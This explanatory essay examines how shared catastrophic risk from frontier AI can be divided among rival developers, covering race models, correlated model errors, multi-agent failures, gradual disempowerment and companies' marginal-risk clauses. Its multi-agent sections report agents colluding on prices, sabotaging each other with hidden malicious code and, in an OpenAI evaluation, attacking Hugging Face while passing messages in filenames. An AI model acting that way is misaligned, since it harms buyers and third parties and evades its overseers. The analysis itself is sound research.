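# Attributing Shared Catastrophic Risk from AI to Individual Developers

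## What is a catastrophe that no single AI developer causes?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers sell into the same markets, their models run on the same networks, and each company sets its pace partly by watching the others. These interactions could cause severe harm that no single company's conduct explains. Attributing shared catastrophic risk means trying to work out each developer's part in such a danger, whether to estimate it beforehand, to establish it after a disaster, or to justify duties and payments.

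The threshold for calling a harm a catastrophe is a matter of convention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses.

Interaction-driven harm is harm that the systems or choices of several actors produce together and that no one actor's conduct explains alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and within minutes took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market, a loss that people were later able to reverse. Developers' choices can also combine to cause harm without any interaction between their systems. For example, if two developers each cut short their safety testing for fear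 that the other will overtake them, the danger comes from both choices together.

By contrast, a fraudster might use one company's model to write malware, or a model might misread an instruction and wipe a hospital's records. Investigators may struggle to establish the facts in either case, but they have one model to examine and one developer who might have built it differently.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

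The vocabulary for this contrast comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on a single agent who could have made the harm much less likely by behaving better. They added a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one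 contested reading this helped bring the war about, even though the trains ran as their designers intended.

Structural risk is a broader idea than interaction-driven harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply it to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Competition shaped that decision, but one company's conduct adequately explains the death. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that builds on their work, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is "structural". Interaction-driven harm is meant as a category, though its edges are blurry. A harm belongs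 to it if an adequate explanation of the harm needs more than one actor.

A closer concept is "diffusion of responsibility", which Critch and Russell (2023) list first among the six types of society-wide AI risk in *TASRA*, with the flash crash as an example. They classify risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The other five types depend on what a technology's creators intended. Diffusion of responsibility covers cases where no single institution is primarily responsible for creating the technology, and Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge against anything the other five miss. A regulator could use this residual category to classify a case as having no main culprit, but not to compare the lesser culprits.

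"Systemic risk" would be an ambiguous name for this kind of catastrophe because people already use the phrase for several different things. In finance, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board prepared for the G20 governments, defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. The reasoning behind this definition is close to the subject of this section. Each bank manages its own risks and returns and has little reason to count the effect on everyone else, and a cluster of banks can be "individually small but collectively significant" because they get into trouble at the same time.

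The EU's AI Act instead ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a model can carry systemic risk even if no other developer is involved. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) points out that this departs from financial usage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a third sense, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as disrupted labour markets and weakened human autonomy.

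### Down the supply chain and across rivals

Most writing on responsibility for AI harm concerns the people and firms that handle one model on its way to the user. Suppose a bank's customer-service agent discloses account details to a stranger. A developer trained the underlying model, a software company turned it into an agent, and the bank put it in front of customers. Dividing responsibility among those three is vertical apportionment. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing it by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. The EU's AI Act divides it by role, with separate duties for model providers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such divisions can fail in practice, noting that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lack the control to do it.

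Shared catastrophic risk poses a problem of horizontal apportionment, which means dividing responsibility among rival developers at the same level whose systems or choices interact. The vertical criteria are of limited use here. Rival developers have the same role, and each may know a good deal about its own model and have real control over it, but knows little about the others' models and controls none of them. In an expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, a panel rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on responsibility for each of 24 risks. General-purpose AI developers received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the risks, as did governments and other governance bodies. This is decent evidence of how experts would divide responsibility between developers and users, but not of how they would divide it among developers, because the survey treats them all as one actor.

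A catastrophe can involve many organisations and still be caused by one developer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens when AI agents from different organisations interact. Some of the failures it describes "do not decompose across individual agents", meaning that the behaviour appears in the system although no agent shows it in isolation, and no single organisation's controls can address it. But the organisations in the report are mostly deployers, the firms that run agents, and a thousand deployers may all have built on the same model. Reid and colleagues note that a flaw in one agent specification can be repeated identically in every copy. If a flaw in one developer's model makes a thousand companies' agents fail at once, the harm is enormous and widespread, but it can still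 be traced to that developer. The horizontal problem begins when agents running on developer A's model and agents running on developer B's model each behave acceptably with agents on the same model, but fail when the two groups interact.

Legal writers have begun to encounter this problem. *Operational Agency* (2026) sets out a method for tracing fault among a developer, a user and an AI agent, then considers platforms where thousands of agents interact and learn strategies from one another. Harmful conduct there may not be traceable to any one person's choices, so the causal analysis would have to include other parties, above all the platform's operator, whose decision to allow unmoderated interaction is itself a decision about safety. This would give a victim somebody to sue, but the developers' shares of responsibility would still be unclear. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is more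 hopeful and points to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as one entity and so avoids dividing the harm among its employees. But rival developers, unlike a firm's employees, don't belong to a common body with assets and a legal identity, so somebody would have to create one.

### Four meanings of "contribution"

Even with the parties fixed, the claim that a developer "contributed" to a catastrophe can mean at least four things:

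- Added probability: the chance of a catastrophe is higher because the developer is active. This is an estimate, and one can make it beforehand.
- Causation: a catastrophe has happened, and the developer's conduct was a cause of it.
- Moral blame: the developer deserves criticism for what it did.
- Legal or financial duty: the developer must take precautions, pay into a fund or compensate victims.

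Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, draw similar distinctions, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, between causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties that come with a role. On their account, causal responsibility is necessary for moral responsibility and legal liability, but not sufficient for either. Moral responsibility also requires that the actor could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame requires, in addition, that the actor fell short of some duty or standard of care. For causal responsibility, they deliberately require only that an actor was *a* cause, not the only or the most important one. This avoids a long philosophical dispute but gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas dividing liability among several developers requires amounts.

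How much a developer raised the probability of a catastrophe, whether it caused one, how much blame it deserves and whether it must pay are four separate questions. A developer that releases a dangerous model untested and gets lucky has greatly raised the probability of a catastrophe without causing one. Another developer might take every known precaution, yet its model contributes to a catastrophe through a chain of events that nobody could have foreseen. That developer is a cause of the catastrophe but deserves little blame. It may still have to pay if the law imposes strict liability for defective products, which does not depend on carelessness.

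Legal consequences can also fall on whoever was closest to the harm. After the 2018 Uber crash, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. The driver had certainly been negligent, but prosecutors did not charge the company, despite what Porter and colleagues call well-documented engineering failures. Even careful studies can combine these meanings of responsibility in one measure. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for a single rating of responsibility, which they defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. A high score for developers may therefore partly reflect their ability to fix a problem they did little to create.

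### Two invented cases

Two small cases, each with three developers (A, B and C), illustrate the remaining terms. The numbers are made up, and no one has measured anything like them. Each row gives the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period if only the developers in that row are active.

| Active developers | Joint-failure case | Any-one-suffices case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A | 1% | 10% |
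| B | 1% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 10% |
| A and B | 6% | 10% |
| A and C | 3% | 10% |
| B and C | 3% | 10% |
| A, B and C | 10% | 10% |

In the joint-failure case, A and B might make agents that occasionally go wrong on their own and go wrong much more often when they operate together. C's model passes work between other companies' agents and spreads their errors, but it is harmless when no such agents are present. The any-one-suffices case might involve a hidden flaw in software that the whole world runs. There is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, any one of the three models is enough to set off the disaster.

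Absolute risk is the full probability or expected harm attached to a system or an industry, without comparison to a baseline. With all three developers active, it is 10% for the industry in both cases. Expert surveys also estimate absolute risk. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics (races among AI developers or states) in the five years to late 2030, if organisations and governments took no additional AI-specific precautions. The average was 7% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Saeri and colleagues caution that such averages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk from any particular company.

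Group risk is the risk that would exist if only a given subset of the developers were active, so every row of the table is a group risk. If A and B were dangerous independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be just under 2%. In the joint-failure case it is 6%, and the additional risk of about four percentage points comes from the interaction between A and B.

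Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation with a given system and a stated baseline without it, so it depends on the baseline chosen. In the joint-failure case, C adds nothing if nobody else is active, two percentage points if A is already active, and four if both A and B are. All three figures are correct. A company that wanted to look harmless would quote the first, and might well have test results that seemed to support it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most current assessments examine isolated models and measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. They add that existing techniques for identifying risk capture complex interactions poorly. An isolated test of C's model bears on the row where C is alone, where the added risk is 0%.

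The any-one-suffices case is an example of overdetermination, meaning that the harm would occur even if any one contributor were removed. Each of the three developers adds ten percentage points of risk if no other developer is active, and zero if at least one rival is. This is a borderline case of interaction-driven harm, since any of the developers could cause the disaster alone. It still counts because, once all three are active, no one developer's conduct explains the disaster, which would have happened without that developer anyway. It also best fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that changing one agent's behaviour barely changes the risk. The joint-failure case does not fit that assumption, because C's withdrawal would cut the risk from 10% to 6%, and A's or B's would cut it to 3%.

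Equal percentages alone do not prove overdetermination. If, instead of sharing a flaw, each model had an independent 10% chance of a fatal defect and only the market leader's model could do damage, every figure in the column would still be 10%. A's presence would not have raised the probability of a catastrophe beforehand. But if A led the market and its defect caused a catastrophe, A would very likely be the reason it happened, because without A another developer would have led, probably with a sound model.

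## How could several developers' systems and choices combine into a catastrophe?

Whether a real danger resembles the joint-failure case or the any-one-suffices case depends on how it would come about. Four routes stand out in the literature: companies race and cut their precautions, models from different companies fail in the same way, agents from different companies interact badly, and individually tolerable changes accumulate. The evidence is uneven. There is a good deal of mathematical work on races and plenty of data on shared errors, mostly from multiple-choice tests. For interacting agents, there are so far a few experiments and incidents, and the case for slow accumulation rests mainly on argument.

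### Races that lower precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

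The upper limit μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can win the race by cutting corners if μ is small, but it gains little by doing so if μ is large, because differences in skill then usually decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it expects to lose ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives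 s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is smaller than en. When μ is larger, every team takes full precautions.

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect. The effect of information is more surprising. For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 60% |
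| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, and it takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close. Extra teams usually increase the risk. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

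This race is very simplified, with one prize, one winner and one possible disaster. Real developers release models every few months and share the market. *To regulate or not* (2019) is more realistic, modeling a race over many rounds in which careful developers spend resources on precautions and move more slowly. But the careless developer bears the risk itself in that model, which fits a scandal that ruins one company better than a catastrophe that affects everyone.

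Some evidence suggests that people behave as race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all pushed participants toward unsafe choices, so appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. The participants were not running AI companies, and here too the risk each player created fell only on that player.

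A deeper objection is that racing may not be rational. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, increases the danger to the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race, all for a prize that may be smaller than it looks. It therefore rejects the usual view that this race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the paper is right, a developer could slow down out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. The race would still be just as dangerous if every developer joined it by mistake.

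Developers sometimes hold back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes filters intended partly to avoid speeding up less careful rivals. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that Anthropic did not plan to release its strongest model, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its own, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it continued its work internally while others slowed down. Withholding releases may therefore only shift the race to internal development.

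Developers in a race react to each other, which complicates attribution. Take three teams with e and μ both equal to 1, none of which knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. Each chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. A team alone in the field would take full precautions because it would have nobody to beat, so every team's stand-alone contribution is zero. If one team withdraws and the other two don't change their behaviour, the winner's AI still has a 67% chance of causing a disaster. The last-in contribution is then also zero, because the teams' contributions duplicate each other. If the two remaining teams instead adjust to the smaller field, they raise their safety level to one half and the risk falls to 50%, so the withdrawal lowers the risk by 17 percentage points. Even then, the contributions don't add up to the total risk, since three times 17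 is about 50, not 67. Any method that measures a developer's contribution by removing it from the race has to state how its rivals would respond.

### Models that fail in the same way

Frontier developers train on overlapping collections of text, use similar methods and build on some of the same software and hardware. Their models could therefore share weaknesses that nobody notices until the models fail together, even if the companies never react to each other.

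Correlation between models' failures makes it more likely that all of them fail at once, but less likely that any of them fails. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of failing at a critical moment. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% and the chance that at least one fails is 27%. If they always fail together, both chances are 10%. Where society relies on one model to check or replace another, correlation is therefore dangerous, since it makes total failure a hundred times more likely in this example. It reduces the risk where a single failure is enough for disaster.

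*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) provides the best-known measurements of how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. The finding about accuracy is more worrying here because frontier developers make the most accurate models. Kim and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they converge on the same errors.

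Different AI models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

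These numbers are easy to overinterpret because a high correlation partly measures justified agreement. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they make the same error, although neither has done anything wrong. Faulty tests also produce agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and in six of the seven cases the test itself was at fault. The Colombian result is also partly reassuring, because although shared errors spoiled the vote, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

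Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, could lead to failures much more serious than wrong answers in an exam. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts can still be very dangerous, because the same trigger may reach many agents at once. If thousands of agents read the same popular website or work in the same code repository, a single feature of that site or repository could trigger misalignment in all of them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* judges that catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment of this kind is likely to be mitigated. Anderson finds the report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates very widespread correlated failures.

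Anderson sensibly suggests that developers monitor their agents with models from a different family, but the findings of Kim and colleagues imply that a monitor from another company is less independent than it seems, particularly if both models are very capable. It is unknown how well correlation between models on exam questions predicts correlation in monitoring.

How contributions combine depends on the harm. If a shared flaw could cause the disaster through any one developer's system, the contributions duplicate each other, as in the any-one-suffices case. If the damage grows with the number of hospitals or banks whose models fail, contributions roughly add up, and each developer's share of deployments would be a reasonable first measure of its contribution. If society can cope with losing a third of its systems but not two thirds, the catastrophe happens only when failures pass a threshold.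 Attribution is harder still when the flaw came from a common dataset or component, because the party best placed to remove it may be a supplier that none of the developers controls.

### Agents from different firms in one market or network

Models that behave acceptably on their own can also behave badly together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination (agents share an aim but get in each other's way), conflict (their aims clash), and collusion (they cooperate against people's interests). Anderson quotes the paper's warning about "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The usual example from before language models is the flash crash of 2010.

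In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments that show all three failures on a small scale. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the one on shared resources, in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single request is harmless, and each agent had a good reason to keep asking because the others were asking too.

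In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents acted as sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Buyers in this kind of game go to the cheapest seller, which normally drives prices down toward cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. An inspector who examined only one of those agents would see a seller matching a competitor's published price, which is ordinary business, and would have to look at the whole group to see the harm to buyers.

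Agents behaved worse when their tasks conflicted. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate a program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Over 120 runs per model, results varied widely. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

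Anthropic based this test on behaviour it had already observed in real-world deployment. The agents all came from one firm, and the result was not a catastrophe. Developers' risk assessments do not yet seem to look for similar behaviour between agents from different companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight pathways to harm from misalignment that Anthropic examines in its August report. They include escaping the company's control and undermining research at other AI developers, but none concerns a clash between Anthropic's agents and another developer's.

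Two more of the experiments help explain why testing models individually can mislead. In one, each agent in a group of four held some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they had in common favoured the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. In the other experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that the design of this work should independently vary the number of sources and the fraction of them that collude. It also points out that people can use reputation to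 decide whom to trust, which these agents could not.

Real incidents, like the experiments, have involved only one developer's agents. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in 2026. The agents left messages for each other in filenames, shared methods of attack, and in at least one case reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models with weakened refusals. It is also unclear how much the agents influenced each other, because an agent probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before it could find the messages.

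Agents from different firms might do better or worse than these. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to behave more variably than copies of one model with near-identical instructions, and that variety would make them less likely to all flood a system at once. But copies of one model may be better at inferring one another's goals, which could help them reach a truce. Ordinary engineering would prevent some of these failures. For example, a limit on requests per agent would have stopped the flood in the job queue. Bad interaction between agents would therefore cause a catastrophe only in a critical system, such as a power grid or a payment network, where agents can act faster than people can intervene and nobody has set such limits.

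Contributions to this kind of harm tend to multiply. If trouble arises when one of developer A's agents meets one of developer B's, a thousand agents from each make a million possible pairs. Halving either population halves the number of pairs, and removing either leaves none. Each developer can therefore be said to account for all of the harm, and their last-in contributions (the harm each adds when the other is already present) sum to twice the total. Congestion differs because it has a threshold. A shared queue can handle everyone's requests up to its capacity, but beyond that point even the smallest user's requests add to the blockage.

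### Tolerable changes that accumulate

The mechanisms so far all end in an identifiable event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that might not. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human audiences and authors. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less, and people have less power to push back when institutions neglect them. Losses in one area can spread to others. For example, if most income comes from machines, their owners gain influence over the state, and the state relies less on taxes from ordinary wages.

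Kulveit and colleagues argue that existing incentives could cause people to lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. No system would have to seize power or even malfunction. A company that replaces a department with software saves money, and its customers may be pleased. Each such decision is defensible, and no regulator would treat it as a step toward catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), makes a similar distinction between decisive risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, and accumulative risks. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic shocks weaken society's ability to recover, until it collapses after an event it would once have survived. Gradual disempowerment can proceed without such a trigger. When there is one, investigators would be tempted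 to blame whoever caused it, although most of the danger came from the earlier damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models an accumulative path in which AI displaces workers until many can no longer afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen downstream of developers, in how society absorbs AI and supports people.

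*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts and points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This criticism is fair, because impoverished customers buy less and frightened voters elect governments that tax or restrict AI, so the process might well slow itself down. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh could reply that such corrections depend on the influence people are losing, and may come too late. There is little evidence to settle this, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more research and data collection.

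Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) explains why one company's good behaviour might make no difference. It describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which are agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter which company plays which part, and robust because they continue if one company changes its behaviour or drops out. In Critch's main example, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, outgrow those that keep people in charge, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. A board that insisted on human control would lose its customers to another company, which would then play the same part. Critch concludes that safety work has to address the interactions between companies as well as each company's AI.

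The argument depends on other companies being able to replace any that stops. Small software firms are easy to replace, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. If one of them stopped, the others might need months or years to fill the gap, and governments could act in that time. Another objection is that if each company's AI really served its owners, it would warn them of a ruinous outcome, and they could ask for rules that bind everyone. Critch's scenario requires that they fail to agree despite the warning, as countries have often failed to agree on climate policy despite good information.

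In accumulative harm, the contributions add up until they reach a threshold. Suppose society can tolerate 100 units of disruption and five developers cause 30 each, for a total of 150. If one developer withdraws, the total falls to 120, which is still too much, so each developer can truthfully claim that its own withdrawal would not have prevented the catastrophe. If any two withdraw, the total falls to 90 and there is no catastrophe. But this assumes that nobody takes over their customers. If Critch is right and the remaining three developers do so, the total returns to 150 and the catastrophe happens even though two developers withdrew.

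## How much risk does one developer add to what its rivals already create?

Every developer in a crowded industry can claim that much of the danger would exist without it. One can test this claim, at least in principle, by calculating the developer's marginal risk. If R(S) is the group risk of a set S of active developers, the marginal risk of a developer that joins them is R(S with the newcomer) − R(S). This difference is the developer's stand-alone contribution when S is empty and its last-in contribution when S contains all its rivals.

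For the two invented cases with developers A, B and C, the subtraction gives these results in percentage points:

| Developer | Joint failure: stand-alone | Joint failure: last-in | Any one suffices: stand-alone | Any one suffices: last-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Actual total risk | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

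In the joint-failure case, B and C create a 3% risk without A, so A's last-in contribution is 10 − 3 = 7 points. B's is also 7, and C's is 10 − 6 = 4. These sum to 18 points, although the whole industry creates only 10, because the danger that arises between A and B vanishes if either withdraws and so counts toward both contributions. Stand-alone contributions sum to only 2 because they leave that danger out. In the any-one-suffices case, the errors are reversed, with stand-alone contributions summing to 30 and last-in contributions to zero.

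If a regulator charged each developer for the expected loss it adds when it joins last, the regulator would collect 1.8 times the total expected loss in the joint-failure case and nothing in the other case, although the public faces a 10% risk in both. Averaging each developer's contribution over every order in which the developers could join would make the total charge equal the expected loss, but it requires more estimates.

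Last-in contributions are useful for showing how the total risk would change if one developer alone stopped. Calculating them requires only the total risk and, for each developer, the risk that would remain without it. But nobody can observe the industry without one of its members, so the estimate of the remaining risk is always a judgement.

### The choice of baseline

Companies usually apply marginal risk to a model instead of a whole developer, and mostly to misuse. They ask how much better a malicious person would do with the new model than without it. Suppose a criminal group planning a devastating cyberattack would have a 10% chance of success with a company's new model. With made-up numbers for the alternatives, the answer could be any of these:

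| What the group would use otherwise | Its chance of success | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8 points |
| Models available in 2023 | 3% | 7 points |
| The company's previous model | 6% | 4 points |
| A rival's current model | 9% | 1 point |

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discusses baselines of this kind and human performance on the same task. It cites Alaga and Chen (2025) for the comparison with an earlier date and gives 2023 as an example.

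A baseline fixed at one date shows how risk accumulates across releases. If each release adds one point of risk over the company's previous model, ten releases add ten points, but no comparison with the previous model shows more than one. A rival's model is also a moving baseline, and the company doesn't control when it moves. When a competitor releases a dangerous model, the measured marginal risk of everyone else's models falls, even though those models are no safer.

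There are still good reasons to measure differences in risk. Catastrophes are too rare to provide much data for estimating an absolute probability, but testers can give two groups of people different tools and compare the results. Other industries also use relative standards. Under the European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB holds newcomers to the standard of good existing systems, whereas some AI companies let a worse rival justify weaker precautions. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they offer is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that several already hold may add little risk, but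 such laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

### Rivals in the companies' safety frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Microsoft and Amazon only compared a model's help with that of tools already available, while the other four went further.

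OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had the most detailed clause. If another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. The other developer's safeguards would therefore determine how far OpenAI could lower its own.

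The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework said the company would adopt some precautions only if others adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version dropped that condition, but still allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This reasoning is plausible for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download one with similar capabilities.

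Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a verbal version of the last-in test, and it has the same weakness as the numerical version. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen using the other. Williams and colleagues note that Meta left unclear how it applied the definition.

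Anthropic broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or would imminently pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the additional risk attributable to it would then be small.

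### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy around this problem in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, presents it as a collective action problem. Before the rewrite, the policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

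Additional duties apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then explain:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
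- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These questions are demanding for a company to answer in public, but Anthropic could answer all of them without estimating the risk that would remain without it, which is the number required for the subtraction. Its definition of marginal risk analysis also refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the dispute is about whether those risks are unavoidable, particularly if rivals make the same argument about Anthropic.

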